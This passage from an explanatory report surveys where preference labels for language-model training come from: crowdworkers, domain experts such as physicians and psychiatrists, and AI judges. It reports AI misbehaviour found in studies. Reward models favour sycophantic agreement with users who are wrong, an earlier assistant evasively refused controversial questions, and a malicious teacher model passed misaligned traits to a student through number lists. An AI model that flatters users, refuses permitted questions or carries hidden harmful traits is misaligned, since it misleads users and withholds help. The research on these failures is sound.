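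Information about working conditions is uneven. Anthropic tried to pay well above California's minimum wage, and 17 of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey said their pay was fair. But a 2023 investigation by *Time* magazine, which Juzek and Ward cite, reported that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Juzek and Ward wrote in 2025 that the major companies keep their feedback procedures obscure, arguably in part to avoid scrutiny over workers who are often underpaid and stressed. This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a model's habit came from workers' tastes or from the pace of their work.

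### Agreement with the user in HH-RLHF

Sharma and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the labels of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of the dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the other features equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen labels correctly, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

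Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that a response would be preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The labels therefore gave some reward to both agreement with users and accuracy. The analysis did not separate cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong.

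Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that distinction three years later. They used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user and to assess whether the user's claim was valid. The grader's labels for inappropriate agreement matched people's in about 92% of test cases. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

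| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| LMArena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, with the rest equal. Much of this preference is harmless or even desirable, because a good answer should agree with a valid claim. The workers' preference for agreement was much weaker when a moral claim was invalid. It was also weaker on high-stakes claims (2.9 points) than on low-stakes ones (12.5), while Arena's volunteers had a stronger preference for agreement on high-stakes claims (16.3 points, compared with 7.8). The two groups judged different conversations, so payment may not explain this difference.

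These results narrow Sharma and colleagues' conclusion without overturning it. Crowdworkers did not reward flattery in all cases, but a reward model trained on many examples in which the user's claim is valid can still learn to score agreement itself highly, and may then do so when the user is wrong. Community Alignment's low figures suggest that collecting data differently can help, though its prompts, answers and labellers all differ from those of HH-RLHF.

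Sharma and colleagues found signs of the problem in the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on the same data. They had an older Claude model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic answers to each misconception and used the reward model to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably also contributed.

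### Overused words

Language models use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than people do. Many companies recruit labellers in the Global South, and some commentators have suggested that these words are more common in their dialects of English. Juzek and Ward tested whether this overuse is linked to human feedback.

The researchers first had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, one from before training on instructions and preferences and one from after, continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. The later version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier version. This comparison can't isolate the effect of preference data, because the later version had also been through supervised fine-tuning and safety training.

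The second step was the experiment with 400 participants, all from the Global South and 90% from Africa. The trained Llama model wrote many versions of each abstract. Juzek and Ward selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many of the words that training had made more common and the other contained few. Of the 4,039 ratings left after the exclusions, 52.4% favoured the version with more of these words.

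The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and everyone saw pairs from the same 30. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same estimate of 52.4%, with a standard error that works out at about 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 56% and includes an even split. The significance they report for this model is for the difference from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%.

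A real preference of 52.4% could still matter, because training amplifies small differences. At the theoretical optimum, it would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6 when β = 0.1 and by about 15,000 when β = 0.01. These figures apply to choices between whole abstracts, so they don't predict how often a model would use any one word. The results for "nuanced" fit the theory poorly. When the version with more overused words contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of ratings favoured that version, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs.

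Even a firm result would not explain why the workers liked these words. The preference might reflect a dialect, or the taste of younger people, since most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Workers who skim unfamiliar text might also take such words as a sign of quality. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same pairs to readers of different ages and regions, with and without time pressure.

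### Where trained contractors do well

One argument for paid labelling is that trained contractors with clear instructions produce fairly consistent labels. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers themselves agreed only 73% of the time, so there may have been little room for improvement.

Reward models trained on some contractors' labels also predicted the choices of others. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. Other contractors, who had labelled no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the model had evidently not just learned the quirks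 of a few individuals.

This evidence supports the claim only for people hired in the same way to do similar work. The new contractors came from the same two companies, so their approval doesn't show what a broader public would prefer. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened team, even though they hadn't taken the screening test. Screening therefore can't be the main reason for the consistency. Clear instructions are a more likely reason, though Ouyang and colleagues did not test this.

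Contractors are most useful when the instructions describe faults they can see in the text. For example, they can tell whether an answer kept to two paragraphs, or whether a summary added details that weren't in the original text. On tasks where answers should use only the information supplied, such as summarisation, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors are less reliable when a judgement depends on facts they can't check, and OpenAI generally told them to skip questions that required expertise they lacked.

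## Judgements by domain experts

Contractors without medical training may reward an answer about drug doses that is clear and polite but dangerously wrong. If contractors instead skip every question that needs expertise, the dataset will contain few labels on medicine, law or advanced programming. Developers therefore increasingly pay physicians, lawyers, programmers and scientists to judge answers in their own fields.

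Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that specialists became necessary as people gave models longer and harder tasks. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had the strongest models, were still hiring specialists. The hiring shows that the companies thought the labels were worth paying for, but not how much the labels improved their models.

AI companies also use expert judgements because much professional work can't be checked automatically the way code can. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their New Job Is to Teach AI to Replace Them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write down in detail what makes, for example, a good financial analysis or advertisement.

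### Recruitment and pay

Developers often find experts through companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. According to 科技迷M, Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One of them, a writer who had lost her job to ChatGPT, joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and checklists of what made the answers ideal. Nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later.

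Advertised pay varies widely. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50–60 an hour to applicants who pass a three-minute interview with an AI and a short paid test. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, platforms' median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour in early December 2026 for jobs open to US residents. A developer who buys "expert" labels therefore needs to ask which experts the supplier hired.

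### HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference is an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA released in 2025. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labelled it. Scale AI supplied the labellers for the first three subsets in the table, and the translation company Translated supplied those for the fourth.

| Subset | Comparisons | Entry requirement | Where most labellers lived | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
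|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist requirement | US 57%, UK 17% | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | Relevant degree | US 59%, UK 17% | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Work in software engineering | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | China 13%, South Korea 7% | 0.857 |

Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and gave a short reason. They could search the web but not use a language model.

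Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Values near 0.9 are very high, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues calculated them after removing much of the disagreement, so the values don't show how often experts agree before filtering. For each pair of answers, the researchers kept only the three ratings closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Suppose five programmers rate a pair −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers mean the first answer is better. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset shows near-perfect agreement that the second answer is better. Like screening workers for agreement, the filter removes the other two programmers' ratings whether those two were careless or had different standards.

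Labels from specialists also didn't guarantee a better reward model in their field. On two tests of judging code, a model trained only on the Code subset scored 65.5% and 54.8%, compared with 68.5% and 66.7% for one trained only on STEM. The researchers suspect this is because they told programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests counted only correctness. Answer length also had a large effect on the scores from a reward model trained on the three English subsets together. This model scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer.

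### How a rubric produces a score

Experts can also write a rubric, a list of criteria that someone else applies. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of health advice, contains 5,000 conversations with rubrics written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HealthBench is not a training set, but a developer can use the same kind of score as a reward.

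Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a grader marks it as met or not met. In its simplest form, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k m_k$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the number of points for criterion *k*, and *m<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. In an invented rubric for chest pain, telling the person to call an ambulance might earn 10 points, plain language 3, and recommending a drug without asking about allergies −6. An answer that does all three scores 7. Comparing the totals of two answers gives a preference label. The physician's judgement now lies in the choice of criteria and weights, so a cheaper grader can apply it to any number of answers.

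In HealthBench that grader is a language model, GPT-4.1. Physicians applied some of the criteria themselves to test its grading. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 of the physicians on 29,511 cases. Two physicians usually judged each case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Much of the 77.5% agreement could arise by chance. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two who answered at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas cite HealthBench's own figures of 55–75% agreement, both between physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. The model therefore agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, which is a fairly low standard.

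### Error or difference of school

Little of the variation in physicians' grades comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explains 2.4% of the variation and the criterion 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% comes from how particular physicians judged particular cases, or from chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so the analysis can't distinguish considered disagreements from mistakes.

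Missing information made disagreement more common. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer. Better prompts would therefore remove some disagreement, but this factor explains only about 3% of the variation.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found a clearer difference between schools of thought. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three US-trained psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, ADHD and other problems. They rated each answer on eight qualities, using five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that gives the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers, ranged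 from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

The experts' ratings were least consistent on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. Expert C gave 92% of answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews, Expert C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

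On this quality, the raters disagree because they hold different standards. Jafari and colleagues conclude the same about the ratings in general, but the evidence for that is weaker. Intraclass correlation also falls when all the answers are about equally good, even if the raters' scores are close. No rater scored the same answer twice, so the study can't measure carelessness. The psychiatrists were interviewed after they had rated the answers, and might have found principles to justify hasty scores.

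Averaging more experts makes the labels more stable. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The psychiatrists' overall reliability was 0.27 for a single rater. Averaging three raters' scores raises it to 0.53, and averaging ten would raise it to 0.79. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern for experts rating simulated counselling. On most scales, reliability was 0.20–0.26 for one expert and 0.79–0.84 for the experts' average. But few experts may agree with a score even when the average is reliable. If half of all psychiatrists shared Expert A's standard and half Expert C's, a large panel would reliably produce a middling score that fits neither standard.

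Experts agree more on some questions than on others. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked answers as correct or incorrect and agreed 84% of the time (kappa 0.61). In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for how much an answer soothed the user but 0.40 for how much it endorsed the user, though the second figure is very uncertain because there were only 60 answers.

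### Who becomes an expert labeller

Choosing labellers by their credentials selects for traits other than knowledge. In its listing, Mercor asks applicants without postgraduate study for a bachelor's degree from "a prestigious institution", which excludes people who learned the same skills elsewhere. Three quarters of HelpSteer3's STEM labellers lived in the United States or Britain. Their location may matter little for algebra, but good medical or legal advice depends on the local health system and laws.

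Labellers must also be willing to do gig work. Mercor hires them as independent contractors for 10–20 hours a week, on projects that can end early. These terms suit a student or a freelancer better than a surgeon with a full schedule, so the specialists who label may differ from those who practise most. High hourly rates probably reduce this effect.

Professional norms may also affect the labels. Doctors and lawyers can face complaints or lawsuits over bad advice, so they may reward warnings and referrals that a user would find unhelpful. But members of the same profession can differ in how they judge caution. In the psychiatrists' study, Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, while Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat. Neither Jafari and colleagues nor Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether fear of liability changes labels.

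Finally, many occupations may have no experts in the process. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 US occupations have a task with at least five prompts in the AI benchmarks it surveyed. It counts 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations as covered, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The map covers benchmarks rather than preference data, and Mercor has a commercial interest in reporting gaps because it sells the missing material. Still, preference data may well have similar gaps.

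### How much of a preference fits into a rubric

A rubric can contain only what its writer can put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measure how much this leaves out. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including software, mathematics, law, academia and fiction. People made these judgements in the ordinary course of their work or reading, and the researchers sort them into three groups:

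- **Community votes:** many people respond separately, through upvotes or citations, for example.
- **Gatekeeper verdicts:** someone accepts or rejects each text, as when a conference accepts a paper.
- **Expert selections:** editors or judges pick the best from a pool, as with a prize.

For each of 42 prediction tasks, the researchers trained two models to predict which texts people favoured. The first saw only how a text scored on stated criteria, which an AI judge or a program had checked. The second also read the text and could learn from past choices things that no criterion described. Accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random winner above a random loser, so guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that words can capture is then

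$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, the two AUCs are 0.665 and 0.792, which gives 57%. Adding more criteria would hardly raise the first AUC, which increased from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144 and has an estimated ceiling of 0.668. The second model might have learned irrelevant cues, such as the time of posting, so the researchers searched for such cues and corrected for them.

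Expert selections were the easiest to put into words and community votes the hardest. In academia the shares were 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptances and 58% for citations. These differences are small, and researchers are the judges in all three cases, so the contrast mainly reflects how a field gathers judgements. The contrast is much larger in fiction, because best-of lists showed no gap. The gap also tended to be wider when more people were involved in a decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups share norms which members learn by taking part. Tasks with many judges differ in other ways too, so the correlation can't establish that explanation.

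Replacing experts with a rubric therefore looks safest where a small panel applies standards it can state. Elsewhere, the rubric may lead to different choices. When the two models favoured different papers, the one given the text was right about acceptance 2.1 times as often as the other, and about citations 4.4 times as often. Before relying on a rubric, a developer should have experts choose between some whole answers and check whether the rubric leads to the same choices. However, no domain expert wrote a rubric for this study, so one written by a good physician or editor might capture more.

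### Scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing AI judges and reward models share scientists' taste. The team invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea.

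AI judges' scores correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 or less on every quality. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, whereas the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The researchers then turned the ratings into pairs and counted how often each system picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher:

| System | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
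| o4-mini Deep Research, as a judge | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, the best existing reward model tested | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

AI judges did somewhat better, at 53–61%, when they compared two hypotheses directly. The judges that scored each hypothesis separately were all 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Still, the near-chance results for Skywork-Reward-V2 show that a reward model can predict general preferences well but scientists' preferences hardly at all.

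Bao and colleagues note that their trained models exceed the 61% rate at which peer reviewers agree with each other. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged conference papers, and agreeing with another reviewer is a different task from predicting one scientist's ratings.

The ratings also reflect the scientists' own biases. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as strongly on its probability of being true as on its novelty. They preferred ideas that resembled their own work, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, regardless of how they rated them. All the scientists knew that an AI had written the ideas, which may explain some of this reluctance. A model trained on willingness to pursue would learn these biases along with the scientists' expertise.

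### Questions outside the field

Expert labels often include judgements for which the expert has no special training. A psychiatrist may know whether repeated disclaimers drive away people in crisis. But weighing that harm against the risk that other users will mistake a chatbot for a therapist is partly a question of values, and patients and their families also have a claim to be heard on it. Jafari and colleagues similarly write that to rely only on clinicians is to decide who gets to define the correct response.

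A debt counsellor can estimate whether the sister in the earlier example will repay a loan and what happens if she doesn't, but professional training doesn't settle whether to lend her the money anyway because she is family. If the counsellor picks the answer that advises refusal, the label combines a professional estimate with a personal view of family duty, and a reward model trained on it can't separate the two.

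## Preferences supplied by AI models

A language model can compare the two answers about the sister in seconds, for a small fraction of a debt counsellor's fee, and then compare a million other pairs. Low cost is the main reason developers use AI feedback. But people still write the standard that the judge model applies, and they choose both the judge and the models that write the answers. Lambert describes how developers first used AI judges to replace human preference labels, then also used them to evaluate models and to grade answers against rubrics during training.

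### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to fix a fault in Anthropic's earlier assistant. Its crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. The new method replaced all human labels about harm with a short list of written principles, the constitution:

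1. **Critique and revision:** A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke it. Asked for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers then instruct it to identify what is harmful or illegal in its answer, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. This repeats several times, each time with a randomly drawn principle.
2. **Fine-tuning:** A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers.
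3. **Comparison:** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model receives both as a multiple-choice question, along with one principle, and the probabilities it gives to the two options become the label.
4. **Preference model:** The researchers mix these AI labels on harmlessness with crowdworkers' labels on helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture, and use it for reinforcement learning.

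*Constitutional AI* says its principles were chosen in "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. The researchers also made less visible choices, such as limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which no principle in the constitution mentions. They did this because the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 when the judge reasoned aloud before answering. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of ln 99, or about 4.6 points, between the two responses, while a label of 60% corresponds to a gap of only 0.4. The limit therefore reduced the gap for a 99% verdict to about an eleventh of its size.

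To test whether a model could judge which of two responses was better, Bai and colleagues wrote 438 comparisons, making about half of them deliberately difficult. Larger models did better, and the largest performed nearly as well as a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers decided the correct answers themselves, so the test measured agreement with Anthropic's staff.

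Crowdworkers preferred the finished model to models trained on human harmlessness labels. They had been told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the workers who supplied the earlier labels had rewarded evasion. Human labellers given the new instructions might have produced a similar improvement, so the result doesn't show that the AI judged harm better than people had.

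The judge applies only one principle from such a list at a time, so each must be broad enough to cover most of what people want. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) instead trains a separate preference model for each narrow principle. This makes it easier to see which principle favoured an answer, but somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

### Labelling pairs directly

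Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used the simplest form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), without critique and revision. They gave a judge, Google's PaLM 2, a description of the task and two candidate answers, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". They ran each pair in both orders, averaged the results and trained a reward model on the averages.

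Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels (RLAIF) to those of the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. In dialogue, they rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels. AI labels still helped when they came from the same checkpoint as the model being trained, so the gain doesn't depend on copying a stronger model.

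Lee and colleagues also had the judge score answers during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. This worked better than their standard method, but it leaves no fixed set of preference pairs to examine afterwards unless the developer saves the judge's scores.

### Scoring answers from many models

UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each answered by four models from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also wrote a critique of each answer with an overall score out of 10. Developers then used the scores to form pairs of answers, usually with the top answer as the winner and one of the other three as the loser.

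A mistake in processing scores can do more damage than a poor judge. The first release of the UltraFeedback dataset contained 2,628 answers with an overall score of 10, many of which should have scored 1. The software company Argilla discovered the error after finding top scores beside harsh critiques. Anyone who had already trained a model on preference pairs built from those scores had taught it to prefer some of the worst answers.

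For *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues used a similar procedure with GPT-4o as the judge, and added answers from their own SFT model to the pool. They chose the winner by averaging the four ratings with equal weight, which allows helpfulness to make up for falsehood. For example, an answer rated 5 for instruction-following, 5 for helpfulness, 3 for honesty and 2 for truthfulness would beat one rated 3, 3, 4 and 4 by 3.75 to 3.5, although it is much less truthful.

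The preference data also depends on which models wrote the responses being compared. If the strongest model usually wins, a model trained on the comparisons learns the winner's habits, including those that have nothing to do with why it won. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 was the judge and also wrote some of the responses it graded.

| What people chose | Constitutional AI | RLAIF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
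| Standard | Written principles | Task instructions | Four rating scales |
| Judge | Anthropic's own model | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 |
| Source of the answers | The model in training | Existing preference datasets | 17 models |
| Use of human labels | Helpfulness only | None in the AI-labelled version | None |

### Specifications as grading standards

The standards have since grown from short lists into long public documents. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for its values instead of listing separate principles. According to the company's announcement, Claude uses this document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. A long document gives the model ranking the responses more guidance than a single sentence would, but the model also has to determine which passages matter in each case.

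OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in 2024 as guidance for its researchers and human labellers. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) describes how the company also uses written safety policies, which overlap with the Spec, to grade answers automatically. A model with the relevant policy in its prompt writes answers and the reasoning behind them. A judge model that can also read the policy selects the best, and OpenAI fine-tunes the model on these with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The judge then scores further answers against the policy during reinforcement learning. Because nobody labels individual answers, people influence this procedure mainly through the wording of the policy and the choice of judge.

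### Order and length

AI judges often favour an answer because of its position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave judges similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 kept the same verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude v1 24%. Newer models still have this problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of research judgement, found that swapping the order of two proposals changed models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

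Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, only partly corrects position bias. Suppose one answer is better by 0.5 points on the judge's internal scale, and coming first adds 2 points. The judge picks the better answer with probability σ(2.5) = 0.92 when it comes first and σ(−1.5) = 0.18 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, whereas a judge without the bias would give σ(0.5) = 0.62. The average still favors the better answer, but by less than half the margin, so a large position bias can hide real differences in quality.

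A bias toward length is harder to correct because a longer answer may be better. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues told one model to be concise or verbose and had a GPT-4 judge compare those answers with the model's normal ones. The win rate was 22.9% for concise answers and 64.3% for verbose ones. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. People also favour longer answers, so checking an AI judge against human labels may not reveal this bias.

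### Judges that favour their own text

An AI judge may prefer its own answers because they are good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models could also recognise their own summaries. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned weaker models to become better or worse at recognising their own summaries, and found that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured them. Fine-tuning changed the judges but not the summaries, so quality can't explain the shift. However, fine-tuning may have changed more about the judges than their ability to recognise their own work.

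The preference can extend to other models that learned from the judge, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call "preference leakage". They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and fine-tuned a separate student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under two judges. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge has an average of 50%, so its score is 20%.

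The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with students built on Mistral 7B and 27.9% with students built on the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so leakage varies with the models involved. Leakage was also weaker when the judge and teacher were different models from the same family, at 8.9% for models in the same series and 2.8% for models in different series.

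Students trained with DPO had a leakage score of about 5%, compared with 23.6% for those trained with supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that a judge mostly recognises text that a student has learned to imitate, and that students pick up less of it from preference pairs. Still, a developer who uses the same model to label pairs and measure progress will overestimate the improvement if the student has learned that model's preferences. A judge from another developer is a better check, though it may have learned from some of the same text.

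### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only properly formatted lists and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% afterwards. Fine-tuning on lists from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

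A harmful trait spread the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none. A developer could not have detected the problem by reading the data, which contained only numbers.

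The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both begin with the same weights, and further training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ<sub>T</sub>. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, where the matrix *J* records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its own weights move by

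$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. If their starting weights differ, the difference in outputs no longer corresponds to Δ<sub>T</sub>, and the guarantee fails. The argument covers only a single small step, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect persists in real training.

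Developers often meet this condition, because Constitutional AI and one version of RLAIF use the same model as judge and student. But the student in these experiments imitated text the teacher wrote, and a preference label contains far less information than a page of text. DPO also makes one answer more likely and the other less likely, so some of a teacher's influence may cancel out if it wrote both. The experiments therefore give more reason for caution about which model writes the answers than about which model labels them.

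### Agreement, cost and shared errors

When people and a model judge the same pairs, the model often agrees with people about as much as people agree with each other. The table gives results from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench, which used expert labellers, and from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used crowdworkers.

| Test | AI judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
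| MT-Bench, ties and order-dependent verdicts included | 66% | 63% |
| MT-Bench, clear verdicts only | 85% | 81% |
| AlpacaFarm | 65% | 66% |

The often-quoted 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human judges excludes ties and cases where GPT-4's choice changed when the answers were shown in a different order. A developer who needs a label for every pair should expect agreement closer to 66%, compared with 33% for random choice among a win, a loss and a tie.

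Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, though their AI judge matched human choices on summaries at most 78% of the time. AlpacaFarm's simulated labels were about 50 times cheaper than crowdworkers' labels.

An AI judge can also be more consistent than people without being more accurate. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and the judge is right 80% of the time but always makes the same mistakes. A majority vote of five people is right 84% of the time, while asking the judge five times still gives 80%. Pooling the answers of real people helps less, because they share some biases.

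For training, repeated mistakes are worse than scattered ones, because a reward model can learn them as a rule. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) argues that a consistent judge with a flawed principle will pass the flaw on efficiently. In AlpacaFarm, optimising too hard against a reward model trained on human labels eventually made answers worse. Labels from a single GPT-4 judge did not reproduce this decline, which appeared only when the researchers made the simulated labels noisier, partly by reversing 25% of them at random. A developer who trains and tests with one consistent judge may therefore get no warning that people have begun to like the answers less.

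### Judging research proposals

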